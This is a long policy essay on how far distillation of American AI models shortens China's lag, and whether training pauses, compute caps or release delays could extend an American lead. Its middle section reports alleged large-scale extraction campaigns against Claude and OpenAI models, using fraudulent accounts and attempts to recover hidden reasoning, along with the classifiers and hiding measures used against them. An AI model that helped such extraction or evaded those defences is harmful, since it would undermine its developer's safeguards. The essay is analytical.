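Distillation lets a follower skip the part of the leader's work that uses the most compute. American developers now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Most attempts fail, so the process uses a lot of compute. A follower that trains on the leader's successful solutions gets much of the benefit without running the failed attempts. It can also target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask (CNAS, 2026).

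According to ChinaTalk, IFP calibrated its estimate on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. DeepSeek trained much smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on worked solutions from R1. Hindustan Times reports that training on 800,000 such examples raised one small model's score on a popular mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Epoch AI gives the results for four of the Qwen models on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The model sizes count only active parameters, those used for each token.

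| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that it let these models reach their GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute, and their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) A developer that cared only about school mathematics could close almost any gap this way. The saving must be far smaller for general capability, and Epoch calls a gain of "several-fold"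 only weakly supported.

Epoch's other examples are no stronger evidence. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other techniques, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are smaller versions distilled from its main ones, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

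At 13-fold yearly growth, a twofold saving equals about three months, a fourfold saving 6.5 months and a sixfold saving a little over eight. IFP's figure is therefore a reasonable middle value, but the R1 results don't establish four as the right multiplier. Hindustan Times reports that researchers put the lag at about three to six months, and that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates it could almost double without distillation. That implies distillation shortens the lag by somewhat less than three to six months.

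The R1 experiments could overstate how much Chinese developers gain from copying American models. DeepSeek was copying its own model, so it had all of R1's reasoning, whereas American developers hide most of their models' reasoning. The best results were also in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But the experiments could instead understate the gain, because real campaigns may collect far more data. Epoch puts the R1 training data at about 4 billion tokens and thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

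More data helps a follower only up to a point, because the follower still has to train on it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that American AI companies set up, states that the result of distillation depends on both how many outputs the follower obtains and how much compute it has. Epoch adds that a model needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. Distillation and chips are therefore partly complements, so a company that loses its chips will also get less out of the data it has collected.

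### Ideas, staff and secondhand training data

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides close behind another to face less wind. Chinese developers can draft in several ways without using the outputs of American models.

The easiest way for Chinese developers to gain from American ones is to learn that something works. When one company makes a breakthrough, others know that the effort will pay off and which direction to search in. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1's compute is a guess.

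American products can also influence what Chinese companies decide to build, a benefit that formulas based on compute don't measure. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that, without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. The company had considered nuclear fusion and air taxis before ChatGPT led its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to conclude that language models were worth pursuing.

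Training materials also get cheaper with time. Frontier developers pay high prices for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and receives a score). Suppliers often sell the same materials more widely months later. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of two identical companies, one of which waits and buys the materials for a tenth of the price. That company gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else.

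Researchers carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some of it spreads through blog posts and gossip. ChinaTalk also lists espionage, which could target research secrets or a model's weights. Stealing a frontier model's weights would give a developer that model immediately, but not the skills and equipment to build the next one. Public evidence is not enough to estimate how many months Chinese developers gain through these channels. ChinaTalk only suspects that, together with distillation, they are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

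Epoch AI is more doubtful that spillovers (ideas that spread to other companies for free) narrow the gap much. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai also use far more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy OpenAI's methods.

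Epoch's strongest point is that spillovers help both sides. American companies read Chinese papers, can study Chinese open-weight models in detail, and sometimes train on their output. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently, then began fine-tuning it (training it on example answers) with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If an idea makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold. A spillover shortens the lag only to the extent that the follower gains more from it than the leader does.

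Distillation is more clearly an advantage of following than the other channels are, because a company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. Epoch concludes that distillation probably makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

### How much Chinese developers do for themselves

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from June, argues that people have oversold the effect of distillation. It accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model an excellent start in reasoning, especially if developers add them before the final stages of training. But it argues that these outputs are not the main source of Chinese progress, and that losing access to them would not slow that progress substantially.

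Chinese developers have produced important methods of their own. Epoch mentions two from DeepSeek. Multi-head Latent Attention reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A shortage of chips may encourage such work, since a company with few chips has more reason to try a risky method that could greatly reduce the number it needs. China also has talented researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degrees there, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay to work.

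However, efficiency can explain the short lag only if Chinese developers improve their methods faster than American ones do, and Epoch finds no good reason to expect that. American companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Some innovations, including the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute the larger the training run, so they favour companies with more chips. Once a Chinese developer publishes an efficient method, American developers can also use it.

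The steadiness of the lag fits both copying and a constant ratio of American to Chinese compute, so it is weak evidence for either. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a constant delay of a few months looks more like a cycle of distillation and release than like independent research. Epoch guesses that compute explains the steady lag, because the overall difference in compute does not seem to have changed much.

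The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. If IFP is right, distillation is worth a fourfold gain in compute, while effective compute grows about 13-fold every year. Over three years, nearly all of the improvement in a Chinese model would come from more chips, better methods and the developer's own training. Without distillation, though, the model would be 13 months behind instead of six. Distillation could therefore halve the American lead without being the main source of Chinese progress.

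ByteDance may soon provide a better test. AI Under Heaven reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling any models except ByteDance's own. The news site The Information attributed the ban to fear of the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to "truly surpass" Claude. If ByteDance keeps to the ban and still stays as close to the frontier as its Chinese rivals, that would be evidence against IFP's estimate.

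### What the American developers allege

Most public evidence about the scale of distillation comes from the companies that say they are its victims. In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published reports of what they called distillation attacks by Chinese firms. Anthropic gave the most detail. It claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, describes those accounts as fraudulent. Toner noted that all three American companies treated the activity as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contract violation.

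MiniMax made roughly 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, according to ChinaTalk's summary of Anthropic's disclosure. DeepSeek and Moonshot together made the other three million or so. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the impact of the three campaigns "very mixed". It also warned that the companies may have used Claude in ways Anthropic never detected.

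The numbers reported in September were much larger. Anthropic said five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, which it said had targeted software engineering and other long tasks. It also accused Xiaomi of collecting customers' coding sessions. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports.

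The September total is more than 11 times the February one, but Chinese distillation may not have grown that fast. Anthropic was looking harder by then and named more companies, and a single company accounted for most of the total. Message counts are also a poor measure of how many months of progress developers gain. A million exchanges that contain complete solutions to hard programming tasks could help a developer more than a hundred million short answers.

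After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House also accused it of training the model on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly obtained from American developers, according to Chris McGuire, whom Froman interviewed.

Moonshot denies that K3 owes its performance to distillation. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. That does not rule out all distillation, since a model with a new architecture can still learn from another model's outputs. The Associated Press reports that China also denies extracting capabilities from American models.

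Other critics object to how American companies describe the practice. Developers everywhere distil their own models, and OpenAI sells business customers tools for doing so, as CNAS notes. Fudan University, in Shanghai, points to a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to curb Chinese competitors. The forum's stated purpose had been safety research. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objected that people in Washington blamed all of China for what three of its many companies had done. Its author had visited those three companies, which Anthropic accused in February.

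The accusers have commercial and political reasons to make distillation look important. Anthropic has called on policymakers to disrupt distillation and tighten controls on compute so that democracies can build a commanding lead by 2028. Still, some evidence does not depend on the American companies' records. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This suggests that they trained on American models' outputs, though some of those outputs could have come from ordinary web pages.

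### Can the defences work?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for some requests that Claude refuses, so that failed attempts cost money. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers now obtain 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says that its red-teamers, testers who act as attackers, once recovered hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 per cent.

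Hindustan Times reports that the defences might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

A 99 per cent cut in data wouldn't mean a 99 per cent cut in the gain from following. If MiniMax did obtain 100 billion tokens, a 90 per cent cut would have left it with 10 billion, more than twice what Epoch says the R1 distillation needed. A 99 per cent cut would have left it with 1 billion, a quarter of what the distillation needed. Whether the cut is 90 or 99 per cent, the two ends of Anthropic's range, could therefore matter more than the nine-point gap suggests. If the defences mainly block reasoning, the lost tokens may also be the most useful ones.

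Hiding the reasoning protects some skills better than others. When the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, the reasoning is nearly everything worth copying. In agentic coding, the customer still sees the finished program and many of the steps towards it, and a developer can run tests to check whether the code works. According to ChinaTalk, agentic coding is the field where Chinese developers have followed most closely, and perhaps the most important one for safety, because a model that can write software on its own can help build its successor or attack other people's systems.

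### The delays of late 2026

In November, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources gave the first sign that these measures were slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but released GLM-5.4 instead, according to the report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

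A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires certain overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA reports that guidance on 1 December gave some operators that already provide such services until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that the department will decide case by case. The source on GLM-5.5 thought the rule could delay the model's release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

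The Reuters account gives less support to the chip shortage that Tom's Hardware named as the cause. The rule had been in force for only a week when the report appeared, and the source mentioned it mainly as a cause of further delay. Moving to a model four times larger could also have caused trouble on its own.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. In the worst case, where it loses all its overseas compute, Moonshot expects this six-month interval to stretch to a year or longer, and Kimi K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027, according to a person with knowledge of the company. Moonshot has been looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

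Chan told VOA that defences against distillation would hurt some Chinese developers sooner than limits on rented compute would, because the defences affect post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model and produces most intermediate releases. Limits on rented compute would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

The compute formula gives a rough estimate of what the chip rule could do. At 13-fold yearly growth, each halving of Chinese compute adds a little over three months to the lag. IFP's 16-fold ratio already counts rented compute, so if the rule removed half of what the leading Chinese developers use, the lag from compute alone would rise from 13 months to about 16. The backward-looking lag can't grow by more than a month each month, so standings from November or December can't yet show the rule's effect.

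Much depends on how well Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them in 2025, failed and had to delay the model's release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). A large training run also needs thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the capacity of Huawei's newest links at less than half of Nvidia's. Z.ai and DeepSeek have since been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

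## Can a developer extend its lead by slowing its training?

A developer probably can't extend its lead while it is slowing its training, though the lead might shrink less than it would if Chinese developers kept their current pace. Several months of Chinese developers' progress comes from American work. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to learn from and would slow down too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) uses this argument to defend limits that apply only in the United States. Under such limits, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil, and weaker models and algorithms to steal.

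The more common view is that Chinese developers would carry on. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage". Dario Amodei supports pacing, but in a passage that Qian quotes, he also assumes that Chinese projects would continue "unpaced" and pull ahead if the United States gave up more than its lead. mtslive's *America First* observes that the two countries' AI industries are not symmetrical, if what the leaders of American AI companies say is true. An executive who says that Chinese companies depend on copying American models can't easily assume that they would keep up full speed without new ones to copy. Both views could still be partly right, because a leader that slows down can also slow its followers but still lose some of its lead.

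### A six-month pause in numbers

This example uses illustrative numbers that resemble the real ones. The leader has 160 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and has been gaining 14 a year. The follower has 152, so the score gap is eight points and the backward-looking lag (how long ago the leader had the follower's current score) is 6.9 months. The leader then stops improving for six months.

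| Follower's pace during the pause | Follower's score afterwards | Score gap | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year, the leader's old pace | 159 | 1 point | 6.9 months |
| 7 points a year | 155.5 | 4.5 points | 9.9 months |
| No progress | 152 | 8 points | 12.9 months |

If the follower improves at the leader's old pace, it has almost caught up in score after six months, but the lag is unchanged. The follower is then at 159 points, which the leader passed about four weeks before the pause, so the lag is still about seven months. If the follower improves at half that pace, the lag grows by three months even though the score gap shrinks by almost half. Someone who looked only at the lag in that case would conclude that the pause had extended the lead.

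Those extra months disappear after the pause ends. Suppose both sides then gain 14 points a year. The follower that slowed to half pace stays 9.9 months behind for almost four more months. When it reaches 160, its lag drops at once to 3.9 months, because the leader was still at 160 on the day it resumed training. A follower that stopped completely ends up 6.9 months behind, the same as before the pause.

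The forward-looking lag better measures how much the leader gains when its follower slows down. At 14 points a year, the follower needs 6.9 months to reach 160. At half that pace, it needs 13.7 months, almost seven months longer. But each month the leader stands still brings the follower a month closer to catching up.

A full pause can't widen the score gap while it lasts, because the leader's best score stays the same and the follower's can't fall. A partial slowdown can widen the gap only if the follower loses more than a point for each point the leader gives up, which would mean that Chinese developers relied on American progress more than American developers do. Suppose the leader halves its pace for six months, giving up 3.5 points, and the follower loses half a point for each of those points. The gap is then 1.75 points smaller than it would have been without the slowdown. To come out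 further ahead, the leader would have to improve faster than the follower afterward.

### What would be left to follow

Models already on sale would stay available during a training pause. Chinese developers could keep collecting their outputs, working out the methods behind them and buying training materials that American companies had used months earlier. When the example's pause begins, the follower can still learn from a model eight points better than its own. It could probably stay close to its old pace for several months, so the most realistic result of a short pause may be the one where the gap almost closes.

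IFP estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by 6.5 months with distillation and 13 months without it, which gives a rough timetable for a longer pause. Suppose the American frontier froze while Chinese compute and methods kept improving at their usual rate. Chinese developers would reach the frozen level after about 6.5 months if distillation stayed fully useful throughout, and after 13 months if it stopped helping immediately. Beyond that level, they would have no stronger American model to copy, and on IFP's figures they could not pass it using their own resources until about the thirteenth month.

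Epoch AI similarly argues that a company short of compute can invent better methods, copy a rival's methods or train on a rival's outputs, but that only inventing its own methods gives it a real chance of overtaking the frontier. Relying on American work would therefore make it harder for Chinese developers to overtake American ones than to catch up with them.

The main objection is that Chinese progress may be largely independent. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains, according to VOA. The evidence fits distillation being worth anywhere from three to eight months. If it is worth three, Chinese developers could pass a frozen American frontier after nine or ten months, and if it is worth eight, they would need more than 14. Astral Codex Ten's account of Chinese strategy suggests a much greater dependence, with smuggled chips and stolen advances keeping the gap at one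 or two years instead of four or five. But those figures are hard to apply because the measured lag has been well under a year.

### Limits on computing power

ChinaTalk considers limits short of a full pause on what companies put into development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. It concludes that these limits would reduce the American lead by "a chunk" but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that Chinese developers would have less American progress to follow. Another is that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls back less than one might expect.

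ChinaTalk draws on several earlier proposals. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. Under pacing, a country would instead choose its speed, going faster when it was comfortable with its security and slower when its institutions couldn't keep up. Leicht adds that nobody yet knows what this would mean in practice.

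The AI Futures Project, a research group, has published some of the most specific proposals for a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues would begin with a pause as a stopgap. Companies might then have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. They would have to publish the code and outputs of their safety research, to discourage them from using it to improve capabilities. Any capability improvements it still produced would be public, so Chinese developers could use them too. The group's preferred final system is a limit on risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, enforced by outside assessors.

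*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share of compute it uses for capability research from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent. Most of the rest then goes to safety research and to classifiers that detect misuse.

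These percentages roughly indicate how big ChinaTalk's "chunk" might be. IFP's figures imply that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and at that rate each halving of compute causes a delay of a little over three months. The table assumes that Chinese developers continue exactly as before.

| Cut in American capability research | Progress lost | What remains of a 6.5-month lead |
|---|---|---|
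| By half | 3.2 months | 3.3 months |
| From 64% of compute to 19% | 5.7 months | 0.8 months |
| From 64% to 15% | 6.8 months | Nothing |
| From 64% to 5% | 11.9 months | Nothing |

A moderate cut is consistent with ChinaTalk's conclusion. The deeper cuts in the AI Futures Project's proposals would use up nearly all of the measured lead or exceed it, unless Chinese developers also slowed down. Even with the two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased American models, a cut to 15 per cent would leave a lead of less than two months.

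The table probably understates the loss from a long slowdown, because it treats a smaller budget as a one-off setback. A company that runs fewer experiments also finds fewer new methods, so the loss would keep growing. Larsen and Dean's own estimate is larger. They expect a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 to cause about a year's delay in the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration driven by AI that improves AI.

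A year is five or six months longer than the measured lag, so the United States would still get there first only if Chinese developers were delayed by at least that difference. Larsen and Dean are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. They also doubt that a year would be enough to make AI safe, and they want governments to use the year to set up more lasting controls.

Tighter chip controls could delay Chinese developers by part of that time. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. By the same formula, losing both would set Chinese developers back a little under three months, almost as much as American developers would lose by halving their capability research. Smaller developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai would suffer most,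 because they are unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but even Tencent's president expects slower training.

American politicians who slowed their own companies would probably take matching steps against Chinese ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. Otherwise opponents could accuse them of handing China a victory. But the United States could tighten chip controls without slowing down, which would give it a larger lead than doing both. The controls would let it slow down with less risk to its lead, but their effect on China isn't a benefit of slowing down.

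### Limits on automated research

A better model can help researchers build the next one sooner, so a lead may compound. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Companies with more compute could then widen their lead even if their rivals' compute grew at the same rate, because they could run more copies of the best models. Limiting automated research would mean giving up some of that advantage.

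Compounding would also make the leader lose more points from a pause. Suppose the leader's pace, now 14 points a year, would double over the coming year. A six-month pause at the start would leave the leader about 12 points lower at the end of that year, compared with seven if its pace had been constant. The delay is six months in both cases, but the leader loses more points per month of delay when its pace is faster.

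*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says it is unclear how much automated research would accelerate progress. It proposes slowing automated research only after that research crosses a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then have to move resources away from the riskiest research, towards work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. Little would be lost if the acceleration never came, but if it came quickly, the slowdown would start just when each month mattered most.

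Lifland and colleagues suggest another kind of limit, under which companies could use a model for AI research only once perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about nine months behind, measured by when models finish training. American researchers would then be using AI about as capable as the newest models available to their Chinese competitors.

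The American side might progress faster even if both sides had equally good AI. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), the United States has about nine times China's compute, and a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Doubling compute doesn't double the speed of research, so Parrack estimates that the American developer would do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable AI. It could match the Chinese developer's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

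### Growing the lead back

If Parrack is right, American developers could rebuild a lead they lost in a slowdown. Suppose that after the pause in the example, the leader again gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 7.4 (14 divided by 1.9). The gap would return to eight points in about 13 months if it had shrunk to one point, and in a little over six months if it had shrunk to 4.5. Parrack also considers a case in which American research spending is only twice China's. By the same relation between compute and speed, American research would then be about 1.4 times as fast as China's, and rebuilding the gap would take about 20 months from one point or ten months from 4.5.

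American developers already have more compute than Chinese developers, but Chinese models have stayed around half a year behind. Chinese developers presumably offset much of the compute advantage by learning from American work. The gap would start growing only if AI did far more of the research than it does now, or if Chinese developers learned less from American work.

A slowdown could help with the second of these. Parrack argues that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can close much of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying secret methods. Frontier developers are not on track to protect themselves against state spies, and a slower pace would give them time to do so. If they used six months to make theft and distillation much harder, Chinese developers would progress more slowly from then on. This seems the most plausible way for a slowdown to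 extend a lead, but it depends entirely on how companies use the time. They could also tighten their security without slowing down.

China might make up for having less compute by putting more of it into one project. In figures that may be out of date, AI Futures Project gives Google about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In its scenario, China gathers 10 per cent into a single national effort, which would equal or exceed OpenAI's total. At a ratio of nine to one between American and Chinese compute, half of China's compute is 5 per cent of the two countries' total. If AI Futures Project's shares still hold, OpenAI would need roughly half of its compute or more to match that, though Parrack thinks an American developer could do so with a small fraction of its own.

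The leader's unused chips could also help it recover faster after a pause. The lost computing time can't be recovered, but the company would keep its chips and probably go on building data centres. If its compute quadruples every year, it will double during a six-month pause. That doubling would equal a little over three months of progress, so larger training runs could make up for about half of the pause soon after it ended. Chinese developers would be adding chips too, so the leader would gain an advantage over them only if its own stock grew faster.

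A sudden catch-up would help a developer's lead but harm safety, because pacing is meant to prevent jumps in capability. Larsen and Dean's plan moves chips to other work and counts idle chips in the audited figures, partly so that a company can't hide research on them. A company could still switch all its chips back to capability research on the day a cap ended.

### One company's pause and a national slowdown

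A company that pauses alone falls behind its American rivals without slowing its Chinese followers, who can keep learning from the other American companies as those companies improve. If the frontier advances at its usual rate, a company that starts at the frontier and stops for six months will end up about seven points behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the best American model by just over five points when it came out in July 2026, so a six-month pause could leave an American company further behind the best American model than Moonshot was.

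The national lead would shrink much less. In Epoch AI's data from September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI released ten of the 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record. If it had released nothing in 2026 and other companies' releases had stayed the same, the best American model in late April would have been Claude Opus 4.7, with 155.93 points, instead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with 161.71. The frontier would have been almost six points lower, or about five months behind. But the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June would have returned it to its actual level of 162.48. If Anthropic had stopped releasing models instead of OpenAI, the frontier in June would have been less than a point lower.

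No company wants to slow down first, because the commercial damage starts at once. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI allowed for this pressure in a 2025 update to its safety framework, which says the company might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

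Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers have signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. Larsen and Dean hope that audited disclosures would let companies believe a rival that said it was slowing down. Fist and colleagues say any policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers and countries. A slowdown by all the leading American developers would spread the commercial cost among them. It would also be the first real test of whether Chinese developers slow down when American ones do.

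### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the late summer of 2026, but the pauses were too short and limited to affect any measure of the lead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company was preparing to deploy. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

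At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point. That is smaller than the one-point difference Epoch AI ignores when it compares the two countries, and much smaller than the 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5's score, which is more than six points wide. Even if every American company had stopped for two months, the frontier would have lost only 2.3 points of progress.

Releases are also too irregular for a short delay to stand out. In Epoch AI's data, a reasoning model set a new record every 53 days on average, but the gaps ranged from 16 to 104 days. The next major release showed no sign of lost time either. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI gave it 167 points, compared with the roughly 165 that the existing trend line had predicted for that date.

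Later in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Parrack estimated in October that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might cause no net delay if it prevented such setbacks.

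A slower schedule might extend a developer's lead by preventing setbacks, but nobody has estimated how many it would prevent. OpenAI's pauses are unlikely to provide an estimate, because other American companies kept releasing models and Chinese developers soon faced new limits on rented compute and stronger defences against distillation. If the lead changes in early 2027, it will be hard to say how much each of these factors, including the pauses, contributed.

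## Can a developer extend its lead by delaying releases?

A developer can probably extend its internal lead, which is measured from its best models whether or not they are released, by delaying releases. It keeps training during the delay, so it avoids most of the loss that a training slowdown would cause, and its followers have only older models to learn from. Its public lead, which counts only released models, may seem to shrink in the meantime. mtslive likewise argues that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly without radically slowing their private progress.

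News reports can blur the difference between training delays and release delays. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, describes a training delay of at least six weeks, which left Anthropic's current models on sale. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* mentions that Anthropic was also delaying the general release of some newer models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse.

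### How the two leads move apart

The example of a six-month pause began with a leader at 160 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gaining 14 points a year, and a follower at 152. If the leader instead trains as usual for six months but releases nothing, its best internal model reaches 167 points while its best public model stays at 160. If the follower slows to half the leader's pace, it reaches 155.5. The gap between their public models would shrink from eight points to 4.5, but the follower would be 11.5 points behind the leader's internal model. Even if the follower gained points as fast as the leader, it would still be eight points behind that model.

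After a training pause, the extra months of lag disappear once the follower passes the level where the leader stopped. The extra lag lasts longer after a release delay because the leader kept training. If both sides then gain 14 points a year, a follower that had slowed to half pace stays 9.9 months behind the leader's internal frontier.

A shrinking public lead can still cause political trouble. Qian points out that Chinese models have trailed in evaluations for the past year, yet people keep describing China as catching up. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said the United States had seemed to be pulling further ahead for months before Kimi K3 left everyone in American AI "a little bit afraid". A long release delay would probably produce more such scares, and so more pressure to end the delay early.

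### ChinaTalk's six-month example

ChinaTalk supposes that following American work saves Chinese developers about six months. If American developers delayed their releases by an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two sides might not change much. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably sustain the true gap and might even widen it.

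The result depends on how much of the delay passes through to the followers. Let *p* be that share. If American models come out six months later, and Chinese models of a given quality then arrive three months later than they otherwise would have, *p* is one half. As long as the leader's own research continues at its usual pace:

internal lag after the delay = internal lag before + *p* × delay

public lag after the delay = public lag before − (1 − *p*) × delay

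The table shows how this works for a six-month delay, assuming both lags start at 6.5 months, as they would if neither side had been holding models back.

| Share of the delay that reaches followers | Internal lag in months | Public lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (*p* = 1) | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| Half of it (*p* = 0.5) | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| None of it (*p* = 0) | 6.5 | 0.5 |

If the release delay sets Chinese developers back by the same amount of time, the public lead stays the same and the internal lead nearly doubles. If it doesn't set them back at all, Chinese models almost catch up with the best American models on sale, but the internal lead doesn't shrink.

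Delaying releases can extend a developer's internal lead only by as much as followers gain from learning from its released models. By the Institute for Progress's figures, Chinese developers would be 13 months behind without distillation, so delaying releases beyond 6.5 months would not extend the internal lead further. If distillation saves them only three months, the limit is three months. The effect would also start slowly, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models already on sale.

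ChinaTalk's example works best if every leading American developer waits and nothing important leaks. It also assumes that waiting doesn't slow the developers' own research and that Chinese developers have no good substitute for new American models.

### When other American companies don't wait

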